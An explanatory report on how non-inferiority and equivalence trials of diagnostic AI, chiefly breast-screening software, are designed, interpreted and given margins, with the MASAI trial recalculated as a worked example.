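# Non-inferiority and equivalence trials of AI diagnostics: design, margins and the CONSORT extension

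## What these trials compare, and the terms they use

A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new test or treatment is not worse than the current one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin, which researchers fix before the trial begins. An equivalence trial applies a margin in both directions, so a new option fails if it is either much better or much worse than the current one. Both designs are well established in drug research. Researchers now also use them to compare artificial intelligence (AI) with the people who read medical images, and CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, has an extension covering both designs.

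Most of the examples in this report come from breast screening, where the largest trials have been done. Many screening programmes have two specialists read every image, so an obvious use for software is to replace one of them. The methods also apply to other diagnostic AI.

### How people read a screening image

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes routine screening in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, every three years. In double reading, two trained readers, who may be radiologists or specialist radiographers, each examine the mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a further human reading that settles whether to recall her. Some centres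 also arbitrate cases that both readers wanted to recall. In Sweden, two radiologists hold a consensus discussion whenever either reader sees something suspicious, and in the United States one radiologist usually reads alone.

Most examinations that a radiologist or an AI system flags at first reading do not lead to a cancer diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in which two radiologists and an AI system each read every examination. At least one of the three flagged 6,002 women. After a consensus discussion, 1,716 of these women were recalled, 414 had a biopsy, and 269 had cancer.

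### Measures of accuracy

The basic measures all come from one small table. Warren and colleagues reran the screening of 45,602 women at two London centres and counted every cancer found within 39 months. The table gives the results of the all-human pathway after arbitration. The counts were calculated from the published percentages, with false alarms rounded to the nearest ten.

| | Cancer within 39 months | No cancer | Total |
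|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 347 | 1,580 | 1,927 |
| Not recalled | 376 | 43,299 | 43,675 |
| Total | 723 | 44,879 | 45,602 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test calls positive, here 347 of 723, or 48.0%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test calls negative, here 43,299 of 44,879, or 96.5%. The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the service calls back, here 4.2%. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers that screening finds per 1,000 women screened, here 7.6. A programme can work out the recall rate and the detection rate soon after screening, because they use only the top row and the grand total. Sensitivity and specificity also use the bottom row, which the programme can fill in only by following up the women who tested negative.

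The sensitivity of two specialists and an arbitration panel is only 48% because of the reference standard, the method used to decide who truly has the disease. The 723 cancers include 136 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one was due, and 235 found at the next screening round three years later. Some of these may not have been visible at the original screen. When only the 352 cancers found in the original round count, the same human pathway has a sensitivity of 92.6%. The reference standard also has a large effect on the figure for software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 54.1% for Google's mammography system with 39 months of follow-up and 91.3% when only screen-detected cancers count. Comparing sensitivities from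 different studies is therefore close to meaningless unless the reference standards match.

AI software produces a score, and someone must choose the operating point, the threshold above which the AI calls an image positive. Human readers do not require this choice in the same form. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots this trade-off over all possible thresholds, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve as one number from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it.

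The AUC is convenient for comparing systems with different scoring scales, but it can hide what matters to a screening service. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, point out that it averages over thresholds no programme would use. Kelly and colleagues met this problem when they ran their system at two London services without letting it affect care. The AUC held at 0.98, but the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team had set the threshold on images from 2016, and the 2023 images were different enough that it no longer suited them. After about two weeks they changed the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

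### What the AI does in the trial

"AI versus humans" describes several comparisons, depending on the job the software has.

The AI can read alone. Kelly and colleagues compared its decisions with those of the first human reader and found that the AI had higher sensitivity (54.1% against 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). The comparator is the current practice against which researchers judge the AI. Here it is a single reader, whose opinion is one of two in the NHS pathway. They also compared the AI with the second reader and with the final human decision, which is a harder test. An AI-only strategy may still involve people. In ScreenTrustCAD, this strategy found 246 cancers against 250 for two radiologists, but any woman the AI flagged still went to a consensus discussion between two radiologists, so humans decided every recall.

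AI can replace one of two readers, so that the trial compares one human plus AI with two humans. Both pathways include human arbitrators, who can greatly affect the results. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the pathway with AI flagged 32.4% of the later interval cancers before arbitration, against 15.4% for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrators rejected most of the AI's extra detections along with its false alarms, so the final sensitivities (49.2% and 48.0%) are of rather little use for judging the software by itself. Some studies use a different pathway, with no arbitration, and recall anyone whom either the AI or the human flags.

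AI can also work as triage, determining how many people read each image. EDITH, a British randomised trial, includes this role. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), one expert reads the images that the AI scores as low-risk and two read those it scores as high-risk, while a very high score sends the case to arbitration regardless of the readers' opinions. The Swedish trial MASAI used a similar scheme. In other versions, no human sees the lowest-scoring images. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes studies in which the software removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from human reading. Triage trials therefore compare two ways of allocating human readers, and the images of a cancer in the low-risk group may have had one fewer reader, or none.

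Finally, the AI can be an aid that marks suspicious areas or displays a score while a human makes the whole decision. The trial then compares readers with the aid to readers without it. In *PROTEUS*, a randomised trial at 20 British centres, clinicians worked with or without AI support to choose patients for invasive coronary angiography after a stress echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart under exertion).

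These differences show up in results. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 breast screening studies, most of them simulations on past data, and found that detection was about the same as with conventional reading, whether AI was used for triage or as an independent reader. Recalls fell by 11% with triage. With AI as an independent reader, they rose by an estimated 12%, but results varied so much between studies that a fall was also possible. Ciurescu and colleagues calculated a single detection ratio across three prospective trials that each gave AI a different role, but advised readers not to use the ratio.

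### Better, no worse, or the same

A superiority trial tests whether the new option is better than the comparator. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by no more than a set amount, called the margin, and an equivalence trial tests whether the two differ by no more than the margin in either direction. One trial can combine these tests, as EDITH does. It tests superiority for cancer detection, where the investigators regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a worthwhile difference, and non-inferiority for recall, where they will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000.

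*Understanding Equivalence and Noninferiority Test* explains that the designs differ in their burden of proof. In an ordinary comparison, the researcher starts by assuming there is no difference and needs strong evidence to reject that assumption. In an equivalence or non-inferiority trial, the researcher starts by assuming that an unacceptable difference exists, and weak evidence is not enough to reject that assumption.

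People often run an ordinary comparison, find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that the two tests perform alike. Suppose a small trial assigns one group of women to two human readers and another to an AI pathway, and each group contains 20 cancers. The humans find 16 (80%) and the AI pathway finds 13 (65%). A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.29, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Yet the AI pathway missed 15 more cancers in every 100, and with so few cases the data are compatible with anything from about 42 points worse to 12 points better. If each group had 400 cancers and the percentages stayed the same, the humans would find 320, the AI pathway would find 260, and the same test would give a p-value below 0.001. The first trial was too small to detect the difference. If a non-significant result counted as proof of similarity, researchers could make that result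 more likely by recruiting fewer women.

The mistake is common in imaging research. In *Unfounded conclusions of equivalence in diagnostic accuracy studies*, May, Guillerman and colleagues (2018) reviewed the abstracts from a 2016 paediatric radiology meeting and found 112 that compared techniques. Of these, 36 contained untested claims of equivalence or similarity, and none of the studies had an equivalence or non-inferiority design. Even careful papers can confuse readers by reporting a non-inferiority result next to a non-significant difference. Warren and colleagues report that the AI pathway was non-inferior in sensitivity and, a few lines later, that cancer detection rates showed no significant difference (p = 0.299). Only the sensitivity result comes from a test of whether the AI pathway was unacceptably worse.

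### Why aim for "no worse"

Researchers run a non-inferiority trial when they expect a new product to offer some benefit other than better accuracy and want to show that it is not much worse than what exists. Chen and Shi, in *Challenges and considerations in non-inferiority trials*, list lower cost, convenience, less invasive treatment and wider access for patients in poor countries among the usual motives in medicine. They add that a non-inferior treatment should not be preferred until it has been shown to have such a benefit.

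In screening, AI is useful mostly because it could save the time of scarce specialists. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028. When the EDITH trial began in Cambridgeshire, Zhang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, that under 1% of British screening mammograms show signs of cancer. Two people currently read every mammogram. If one reader with software does about as well, the programme saves many hours of reading time. A health service might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange, particularly where patients would otherwise wait a long time for results.

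But the saving is also an empirical claim, and it is smaller than "one reader instead of two" implies. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI cut initial human reads by 46% rather than half, because the AI could not process some examinations. Arbitrations rose by 60%. Counting each arbitration as five ordinary reads, the total saving was 32%. On their numbers, an arbitration would have to take as much work as about 25 reads before the saving vanished, so the conclusion that AI saves work looks fairly safe, though arbitration may fall on the senior staff who are hardest to find. The argument for testing non-inferiority is weaker when an AI aid leaves every human read in place. Unless the aid saves time or money in some other way, it has no benefit to offset a loss of accuracy, and superiority would be the more natural thing to test.

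### Three kinds of study that use the word

Papers report "non-inferior" results from different kinds of study. Warren and colleagues carried out a retrospective reader study. They took old mammograms, kept the first readers' historical decisions, and asked 22 readers to arbitrate the cases afresh, with no effect on anyone's care. A retrospective study can be large and draw on years of follow-up, but it cannot show what would have happened to a woman whom the AI flagged but the service had sent home. The setting may also affect how well humans do. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI clearly beat radiologists on mammograms in reader studies (an AUC of 0.87 against 0.81) but did only about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the mammograms of consecutive screening patients.

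ScreenTrustCAD was a prospective paired study. Two radiologists and the AI read the same new mammograms without seeing each other's results, and a flag from any of them could lead to a real recall and biopsy. One radiologist plus AI led to 261 cancer diagnoses and two radiologists led to 250, and the researchers declared non-inferiority against a margin of a 15% relative loss. Warren and colleagues had used a margin of five percentage points of sensitivity, so the two findings rule out different losses and also come from different methods. Women with three negative readings had no biopsy, so ScreenTrustCAD can compare the number of cancers each pathway found but cannot give the sensitivity of either.

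In a randomised trial, each woman goes through only one pathway. EDITH, which plans to include 660,000 women, allocates whole clinic days to ordinary double reading, AI as second reader or AI as triage. Because nobody in the double-reading group benefits from an AI flag, the investigators can later compare the number of interval cancers in each group, which a paired study cannot do cleanly. The main analysis of detection and recall will come before the interval cancers have been counted. The final analysis will come only after a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up.

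## How a confidence interval decides non-inferiority

Any trial would have given a slightly different result with a different sample of patients. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. A trial shows non-inferiority if even the unfavourable end of this interval falls within the margin.

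### The hypotheses and the test

Suppose a trial compares the sensitivity of an AI pathway with that of human readers, and d is the AI's true sensitivity minus the humans'. With a margin of five percentage points, the null hypothesis (the assumption that the researchers try to reject) is that the AI is worse by five points or more (d ≤ −5), and the alternative is that d > −5. An ordinary superiority test would instead have d = 0 as its null hypothesis.

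Many trials measure a ratio instead. For a harm such as interval cancers, let R be the rate with AI divided by the rate with standard reading, so values above 1 favour standard reading. If the researchers will accept up to 20% more interval cancers, the null hypothesis is R ≥ 1.20 and the alternative is R < 1.20. The calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio because chance variation is more symmetrical on that scale.

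To test the difference in sensitivity, the researchers add the five-point margin to the observed difference and divide by the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from trial to trial. They reject the null hypothesis if the result is above 1.96. An AI that was truly five points worse would pass this test only 2.5% of the time. The test is one-sided because it guards only against accepting an AI that is five or more points worse.

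Rearranged, the condition is that the observed difference minus 1.96 standard errors must lie above −5. The left-hand quantity is the lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which leaves out 2.5% at each end. The one-sided test and the interval therefore give the same result, as long as both use the same approximation. Some trials test at a one-sided 5% level, which corresponds to a 90% interval and makes the test easier to pass.

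### Where the interval can fall

The table gives some invented results for a trial with a five-point margin. Negative numbers mean that the AI had lower sensitivity.

| 95% interval for AI minus human sensitivity, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +1 to +6 | Non-inferior and also superior |
| −3 to +4 | Non-inferior, with no difference shown in either direction |
| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior, yet significantly worse |
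| −8 to +2 | Inconclusive |
| −8 to −1 | Significantly worse, possibly by more than the margin |
| −12 to −6 | Worse by more than the margin |

An interval from −8 to +2 does not show that the AI is inferior. The trial was too small to tell, and an AI with the same sensitivity as the humans could easily produce this result.

When an AI is worse than standard care by less than the margin, a large enough trial should find it both non-inferior and significantly worse. This happens most easily with common outcomes such as recalls. Suppose that each group has 50,000 women, and that standard reading recalls 2,000 of them and the AI pathway 2,150. The recall rate is 0.3 percentage points higher with AI, with a confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.55. If the margin was one point, the AI pathway is non-inferior because the whole interval is below one. It also recalls significantly more women,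 because the whole interval is above zero. A paper that reports only non-inferiority leaves out the increase in recalls, which a health service would want to know about.

### The MASAI result

MASAI, the Swedish triage trial, is the largest completed trial of this kind. It is a useful example because its result came close to the margin. The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for examinations scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

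The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. In 2023, while follow-up was still under way, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reported a margin of 20% more interval cancers than in the control group, which the researchers had set by considering "the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), gives the same margin and reason. Neither document explains why the trade-off led to 20% rather than 10% or 30%. At the rate later seen in the control group, the margin amounts to about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

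Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomised 105,934 women, and the analysis excluded 19. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

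Readers can recalculate this interval from four numbers. Lund University's press release *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI and 93 among 52,872 women screened without it.

1. The rates are 82 ÷ 53,043 and 93 ÷ 52,872, and their ratio is 0.879. The natural logarithm of 0.879 is −0.129.
2. The standard error of the logarithm is close to √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.151.
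3. Multiplying 0.151 by 1.96 gives 0.297, so the interval on the logarithmic scale runs from −0.426 to 0.168.
4. Converting back to ratios gives 0.65 to 1.18.

In the second step, the precision of the result depends on the 175 cancers and hardly at all on the number of women, although more than 100,000 took part.

The result cleared the margin narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end would have been 1.21 and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority. It would also have failed with the actual counts if the margin had been 15%. An exact calculation, which avoids the large-sample approximation above, puts the upper end just under 1.20. The result is still valid because the investigators published the margin before they knew the outcome, but how reassuring it is depends heavily on whether 20% was a sensible margin.

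The "p=0.41" that Gommers and colleagues print directly after the interval comes from a test of whether the two rates differ at all, though a reader could easily take it as the p-value for non-inferiority. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, gives 0.41 for these counts when the null hypothesis is "no difference". A test against the 20% margin gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, just under the 0.025 needed.

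### Why the trial does not establish a 12% reduction

A ratio of 0.88 means the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, and most public accounts led with that figure. Lund University put "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, said in *MASAI RCT* (2026) that the software contributed to a 12% reduction. Hall's trade-press article, *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026), referred to "significant decreases" in interval cancer rates, which is wrong if "significant" is meant statistically.

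The trial recorded fewer interval cancers with AI-supported reading (82) than without it (93), but it has not shown that the AI caused the gap or that other women could expect the same benefit. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, a range that includes zero difference. If AI-supported reading had no effect on interval cancers, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about two trials out of five. A 12% reduction is still the best single estimate, and a real reduction is more likely than a real increase.

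*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the investigators' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority", but lists among its key takeaways that AI reduced interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, more carefully calls the 12% reduction "nonsignificant in the noninferiority design".

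Claims about the most dangerous cancers have even less support. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the control group. For non-luminal A cancers, which tend to be more aggressive, the counts were 43 and 59. The widely reported "27% fewer aggressive cancers" comes from these last two counts. The method used above gives an interval for their ratio from about 0.49 to 1.08, which also includes 1, meaning no difference. Gommers and colleagues present the counts as descriptive, and Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) notes that the trial did not have the power to compare them formally.

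MASAI did not measure survival, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses had breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) as an endpoint. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* nevertheless called the trial the first to show that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer.

Outside radiologists were mostly enthusiastic. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh told Hall that the results were "favorable by every metric" and that replacing a second human reader in Europe was an excellent use of AI. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, treated the 12% as an established and clinically relevant improvement in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026). They mostly cautioned that the findings might not apply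 elsewhere, because the trial covered only Sweden, one AI system and one screening round, and its comparator was double reading, which American clinics seldom use. Those concerns are reasonable, but the width of the confidence interval is a more basic one because it applies even in Sweden.

### Detection, workload and sensitivity

The evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers at screening is much stronger. Two MASAI reports covered cancer detection before the interval cancer data were ready.

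The early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Lång and colleagues had decided they could stop the trial if detection in the AI group fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the 5 they expected from standard reading. This limit was lenient, since reaching it would have meant losing two in every five detected cancers. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a ratio of 1.2 with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.5. The paper calls these rates "similar", which understates the result, because the interval almost excludes a loss and extends to a 50% gain.

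*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on the whole trial. Radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000. The ratio was 1.29, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.51, so the trial showed superiority in cancer detection. The number of screen readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Recalls were "not significantly higher" with AI, but the interval for their ratio ran from 0.99 to 1.17, so an increase of up to 17% remains possible. For false positives the ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.11.

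The final analysis added sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity could rise significantly without a significant fall in interval cancers because the trial calculates it as screen-detected cancers divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers (338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without). Detecting more cancers at screening raises this figure even if no woman is spared an interval cancer. If there had been 93 interval cancers in the AI group, as there were in the group without AI, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra detections.

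It is harder to say whether those extra detections helped anyone. Randomisation should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these would probably have appeared at the next screening round or later, and finding them early may be a benefit. Others may be overdiagnosis, the detection of lesions that would never have progressed. According to Springer Medicine, Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti raised this possibility about in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, in a comment published with the early safety analysis. The full data are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues counted 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without, but found no increase in the lowest grade, and most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones.

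### How many patients a trial needs

Before a trial starts, its designers choose its power, the probability that it will succeed if their assumptions about the truth are correct. For a difference between two proportions, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (margin − true loss)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true proportions in the two groups, 1.96 comes from the one-sided 2.5% test, and 0.84 gives 80% power. The true loss is how much worse the new option really is, and is negative if the new option is better.

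Suppose the AI and the humans both have a sensitivity of 80%. Each group then needs about 250 cancers for a margin of ten percentage points, and about 1,000 for a margin of five. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cancers needed because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the margin. At around eight cancers per 1,000 women, each group would need to screen about 125,000 women to include 1,000 cancers.

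For the ratio of two rare events, a similar formula applies on the logarithmic scale:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/p₁ + 1/p₂) ÷ (ln margin − ln true ratio)²

The next table shows how many women each group would need for 80% power, using this formula and MASAI's control rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

| True interval cancer rate with AI | 20% margin | 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Same as standard reading | 268,000 | 982,000 |
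| 10% lower | 114,000 | 234,000 |
| 24% lower | 50,000 | 76,000 |

If the two methods are truly equal, halving the margin makes the trial 3.7 times as large. The increase is much smaller if the AI is better, because the distance between the true difference and the margin then shrinks by less than half.

MASAI planned to enrol 100,000 women in total, which Lång and colleagues expected to give at least 80% power. They do not state the true ratio they assumed, but if they had assumed equal rates, they would have needed more than five times as many women. The planned size makes sense only if they expected AI to cut interval cancers by about a fifth or a quarter. Consistent with this, Lång told AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening* when the trial began that the team expected interval cancers to fall, and that in an earlier retrospective study AI had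 identified about 20% of them at the original screening.

This was a legitimate way to plan a trial, but a risky one. If AI-supported reading had been exactly as good as double reading, a trial of MASAI's size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing non-inferiority. Readers would then have learned little about the AI from a failed result. Designers who expect no advantage and want a margin tighter than 20% would need either a very large trial or a more common outcome than interval cancers. Paired studies can often be done with fewer patients.

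### Moving between non-inferiority and superiority

Once a trial has shown non-inferiority, the investigators can usually use the full significance level to test whether the new option is better. Running several tests normally increases the risk of a false positive and calls for a correction, but this sequence usually doesn't need one.

Testing for both non-inferiority and superiority needs no correction for multiple testing because both conclusions come from the same confidence interval. For interval cancers, non-inferiority requires the whole confidence interval to lie below 1.20, and superiority requires it to lie below 1. Either claim can be false only if the confidence interval lies entirely below the true ratio, which happens at most 2.5% of the time, whether one claim is made or both.

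In MASAI, Lång and colleagues planned to test superiority as a secondary hypothesis. According to the registry entry, they would call AI superior if the interval cancer rate was "statistically and clinically significantly lower". AI met the criterion for non-inferiority but not for superiority.

This argument covers only one outcome. Sensitivity, detection and recall each have their own interval and their own chance of error, so a non-inferior interval cancer rate does not justify testing them without correction. MASAI registered nine secondary outcomes, and a simple correction for nine tests would lower the cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.0056. The p-value of 0.0021 for cancer detection would still be significant. The p-value of 0.031 for sensitivity would not be significant even after a correction for two tests, which would lower the cut-off to 0.025.

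Switching from superiority to non-inferiority is riskier than the reverse. Suppose a trial set out to show that AI reduces interval cancers, failed, and obtained the same interval as MASAI, 0.65 to 1.18. If the investigators had registered a 20% margin beforehand, they could still report that the AI was non-inferior, because one interval can test both claims in either order. Without a registered margin, they would be choosing one after seeing that the interval ended at 1.18. The trial would succeed with a margin of 20% and fail with a margin of 15%, so they would have an incentive to choose 20%. Because every interval has an upper end, someone who chooses the margin afterwards can always find one that the trial passes.

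## How the margin is chosen

The confidence-interval test can be run with any margin, even a poorly chosen one. For drugs, regulators have a method of choosing the margin that starts from evidence about the comparator. Researchers who test diagnostic AI can seldom use it, so they rely mostly on judgement and habit.

### The method for drugs

The standard account is the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). It addresses the problem that when a serious disease already has an effective treatment, researchers cannot ethically give half the patients a placebo. They instead compare the new drug with the existing one and have to infer whether the new drug would have beaten a placebo. If the existing drug has only a small benefit, a new drug that is slightly worse may have none.

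The FDA defines two margins. M1 is the whole effect that the comparator is assumed to have over placebo. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that clinicians would accept, and it can never be larger than M1. A trial that rules out a loss of M1 shows that the new drug has some effect, but it must rule out a loss of M2 to show that the effect is clinically acceptable.

The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The comparator was an older drug, streptokinase.

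1. The FDA pooled the placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase. The drug had reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points. The FDA took the cautious figure, 2.1, as M1.
2. It decided on clinical grounds that a new drug must keep at least half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points.
3. The new trial then had to rule out a rise in mortality of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

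Only the first step comes from data, and choosing half is a judgement, though a common one. Chen and Shi describe the same choice in IDEA, a set of trials that compared three months of chemotherapy for colon cancer with the usual six. The investigators would accept losing half of the survival gain that an earlier trial had shown for oxaliplatin. The confidence interval for overall survival ended exactly on the margin, so they could not claim non-inferiority.

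M1 also depends on the constancy assumption, which is that the comparator works as well now as it did in the old trials. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a class of heart-failure drugs. Their benefit was clear in trials done before other effective drugs became standard, but nobody knows how much they add today.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) will replace a 2005 guideline on margins and a 2000 paper on switching between superiority and non-inferiority. Consultation ended on 31 May 2026, and the agency still lists the text as a draft. The FDA's current final guidance dates from 2016.

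The draft separates two aims that people often confuse. The first is to show that a new drug would beat placebo, and for this it makes sense to choose a margin that preserves a fraction of the comparator's effect. If that effect has a confidence interval from 10 to 16, a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of it. The second aim is to show that the new drug is not unacceptably worse than the comparator. Preserving a fraction is not enough to justify the margin here, because a comparator with a very large effect would allow a very large loss, and patients might reasonably object. The draft calls for a justification based on what patients would lose, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives.

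The two regulators also differ on how a drug's other advantages should affect the margin. The FDA says a larger M2 may be justified if the new drug is shown to have another important advantage, such as better safety. Under the European draft, assumed advantages do not justify a wider margin at the planning stage, but regulators would weigh them after the trial has demonstrated them. Both documents concern medicines, but the disagreement matters for AI because its main expected advantage, saving specialists' time, is usually an assumption when the trial begins.

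### Why it transfers poorly to diagnostics

To estimate M1 for a human reader, researchers would need a trial of reading against no reading, in which nobody looked at some of the women's mammograms, and no ethics committee would allow that. Older randomised trials compared screening with no screening, but they measured deaths under a whole programme, including treatment, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how many deaths would follow from a five-point loss of sensitivity.

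The missing figure can be calculated, but the resulting margin is absurdly wide. A service that recalled 4.2% of women at random would, on average, recall 4.2% of those with cancer. The human pathway in the London study described earlier recalled the same share of women and had a sensitivity of 48.0%. M1 would then be about 44 percentage points. If the margin were half of that, 22 points, an AI could miss nearly half of the cancers that humans find and still count as non-inferior. The European draft warns about this problem.

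M1 is more useful when AI replaces the second reader, because "placebo" then means having no second reader. Kelly and colleagues' study of Google's system in five NHS screening services allows a rough estimate. The first reader alone flagged 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women, and screening found 8.03 after a second reader and any arbitration. Out of the 2,001 cancers in the study, those are sensitivities of about 43.7% and 46.5%. The second reader and arbitration therefore added about 2.8 percentage points of sensitivity and, by lowering the recall rate from 5.5% to 4.0%, about 1.5 points of specificity.

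A five-point margin is larger than either gain. A service could drop its second readers without replacing them and, in a large enough study, still be declared non-inferior to double reading on both measures. Five points is therefore too wide for a trial of AI as second reader under the FDA's rule that M2 cannot exceed M1. The estimate is imperfect because first readers knew that a colleague would follow them and most second readers could see the first opinion, but the true gains would have to be much larger for a five-point margin to satisfy the rule. The London study used five points for the sensitivity of its whole pathway. Its AI pathway was 1.2 points more sensitive, but one that was a few points less sensitive could also have been declared non-inferior.

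### Variation between readers

One substitute for M1 is the amount by which human readers already differ. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, final recall rates ranged from 3.2% at one service to 4.9% at another. If the NHS tolerates this gap of 17 recalls per 1,000 women, a change in recall of no more than that from using AI seems tolerable too.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs*, also used human variation as a benchmark. They compared the AI's agreement with the reference standard to the agreement among dentists, and found the two comparable for seven of eight kinds of finding, the exception being tooth decay.

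Comparing the AI with the variation between human readers is informative, but that variation makes a poor margin. Tolerating variation does not mean accepting its lower end as the standard. If every reader performed at the lower end of the range, average performance would fall, and a single AI product installed across a country could have that effect. Perversely, the margin also widens when readers agree less with each other, which makes it easier for the software to pass.

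### The recurring five points

Most studies choose the margin by clinical judgement, guided by earlier studies. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023) are unusually open about their choice in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*. They tested an unnamed commercial product on mammograms from 26,000 women at two English centres. They say the traditional margin was ten percentage points, citing a 2008 trial of older detection software. They chose five because a ten-point difference would matter clinically, and noted that other AI studies had used five. They also called the five-point margin "potentially still too large" and asked for discussions to settle an acceptable figure before future evaluations.

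Kelly and colleagues also used a margin of five points, which their trial management group agreed in advance. The paper calls this margin "stringent" compared with earlier breast screening research, citing the same 2008 trial among others. Five points is stricter than ten, but nobody seems to have shown that a ten-point margin was reasonable.

Studies of quite different tasks have used the same 5% margin. Sarfati, Bône and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable deep learning method for early hepatocellular carcinoma diagnosis*, used it to compare software with a standard scoring system for small liver lesions on CT scans, citing previous deep learning studies of liver cancer that had used 5%. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, applied it to sensitivity and specificity for a type of heart attack,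 and Wang and colleagues applied it to dental X-rays. Neither of the last two papers explains the choice of margin in its methods section.

Precedent has some value, since a shared margin stops each team from choosing the one that suits it. But a five-point margin has different consequences in each of these settings. In the dental study, accuracy is measured per tooth. Its Taiwanese patients had about 25 teeth each and, on average, 0.8 of the dark areas at the root tip that can indicate infection. A five-point loss of specificity for this finding would mean about 1.2 more healthy teeth wrongly flagged per patient, more than the number of real findings.

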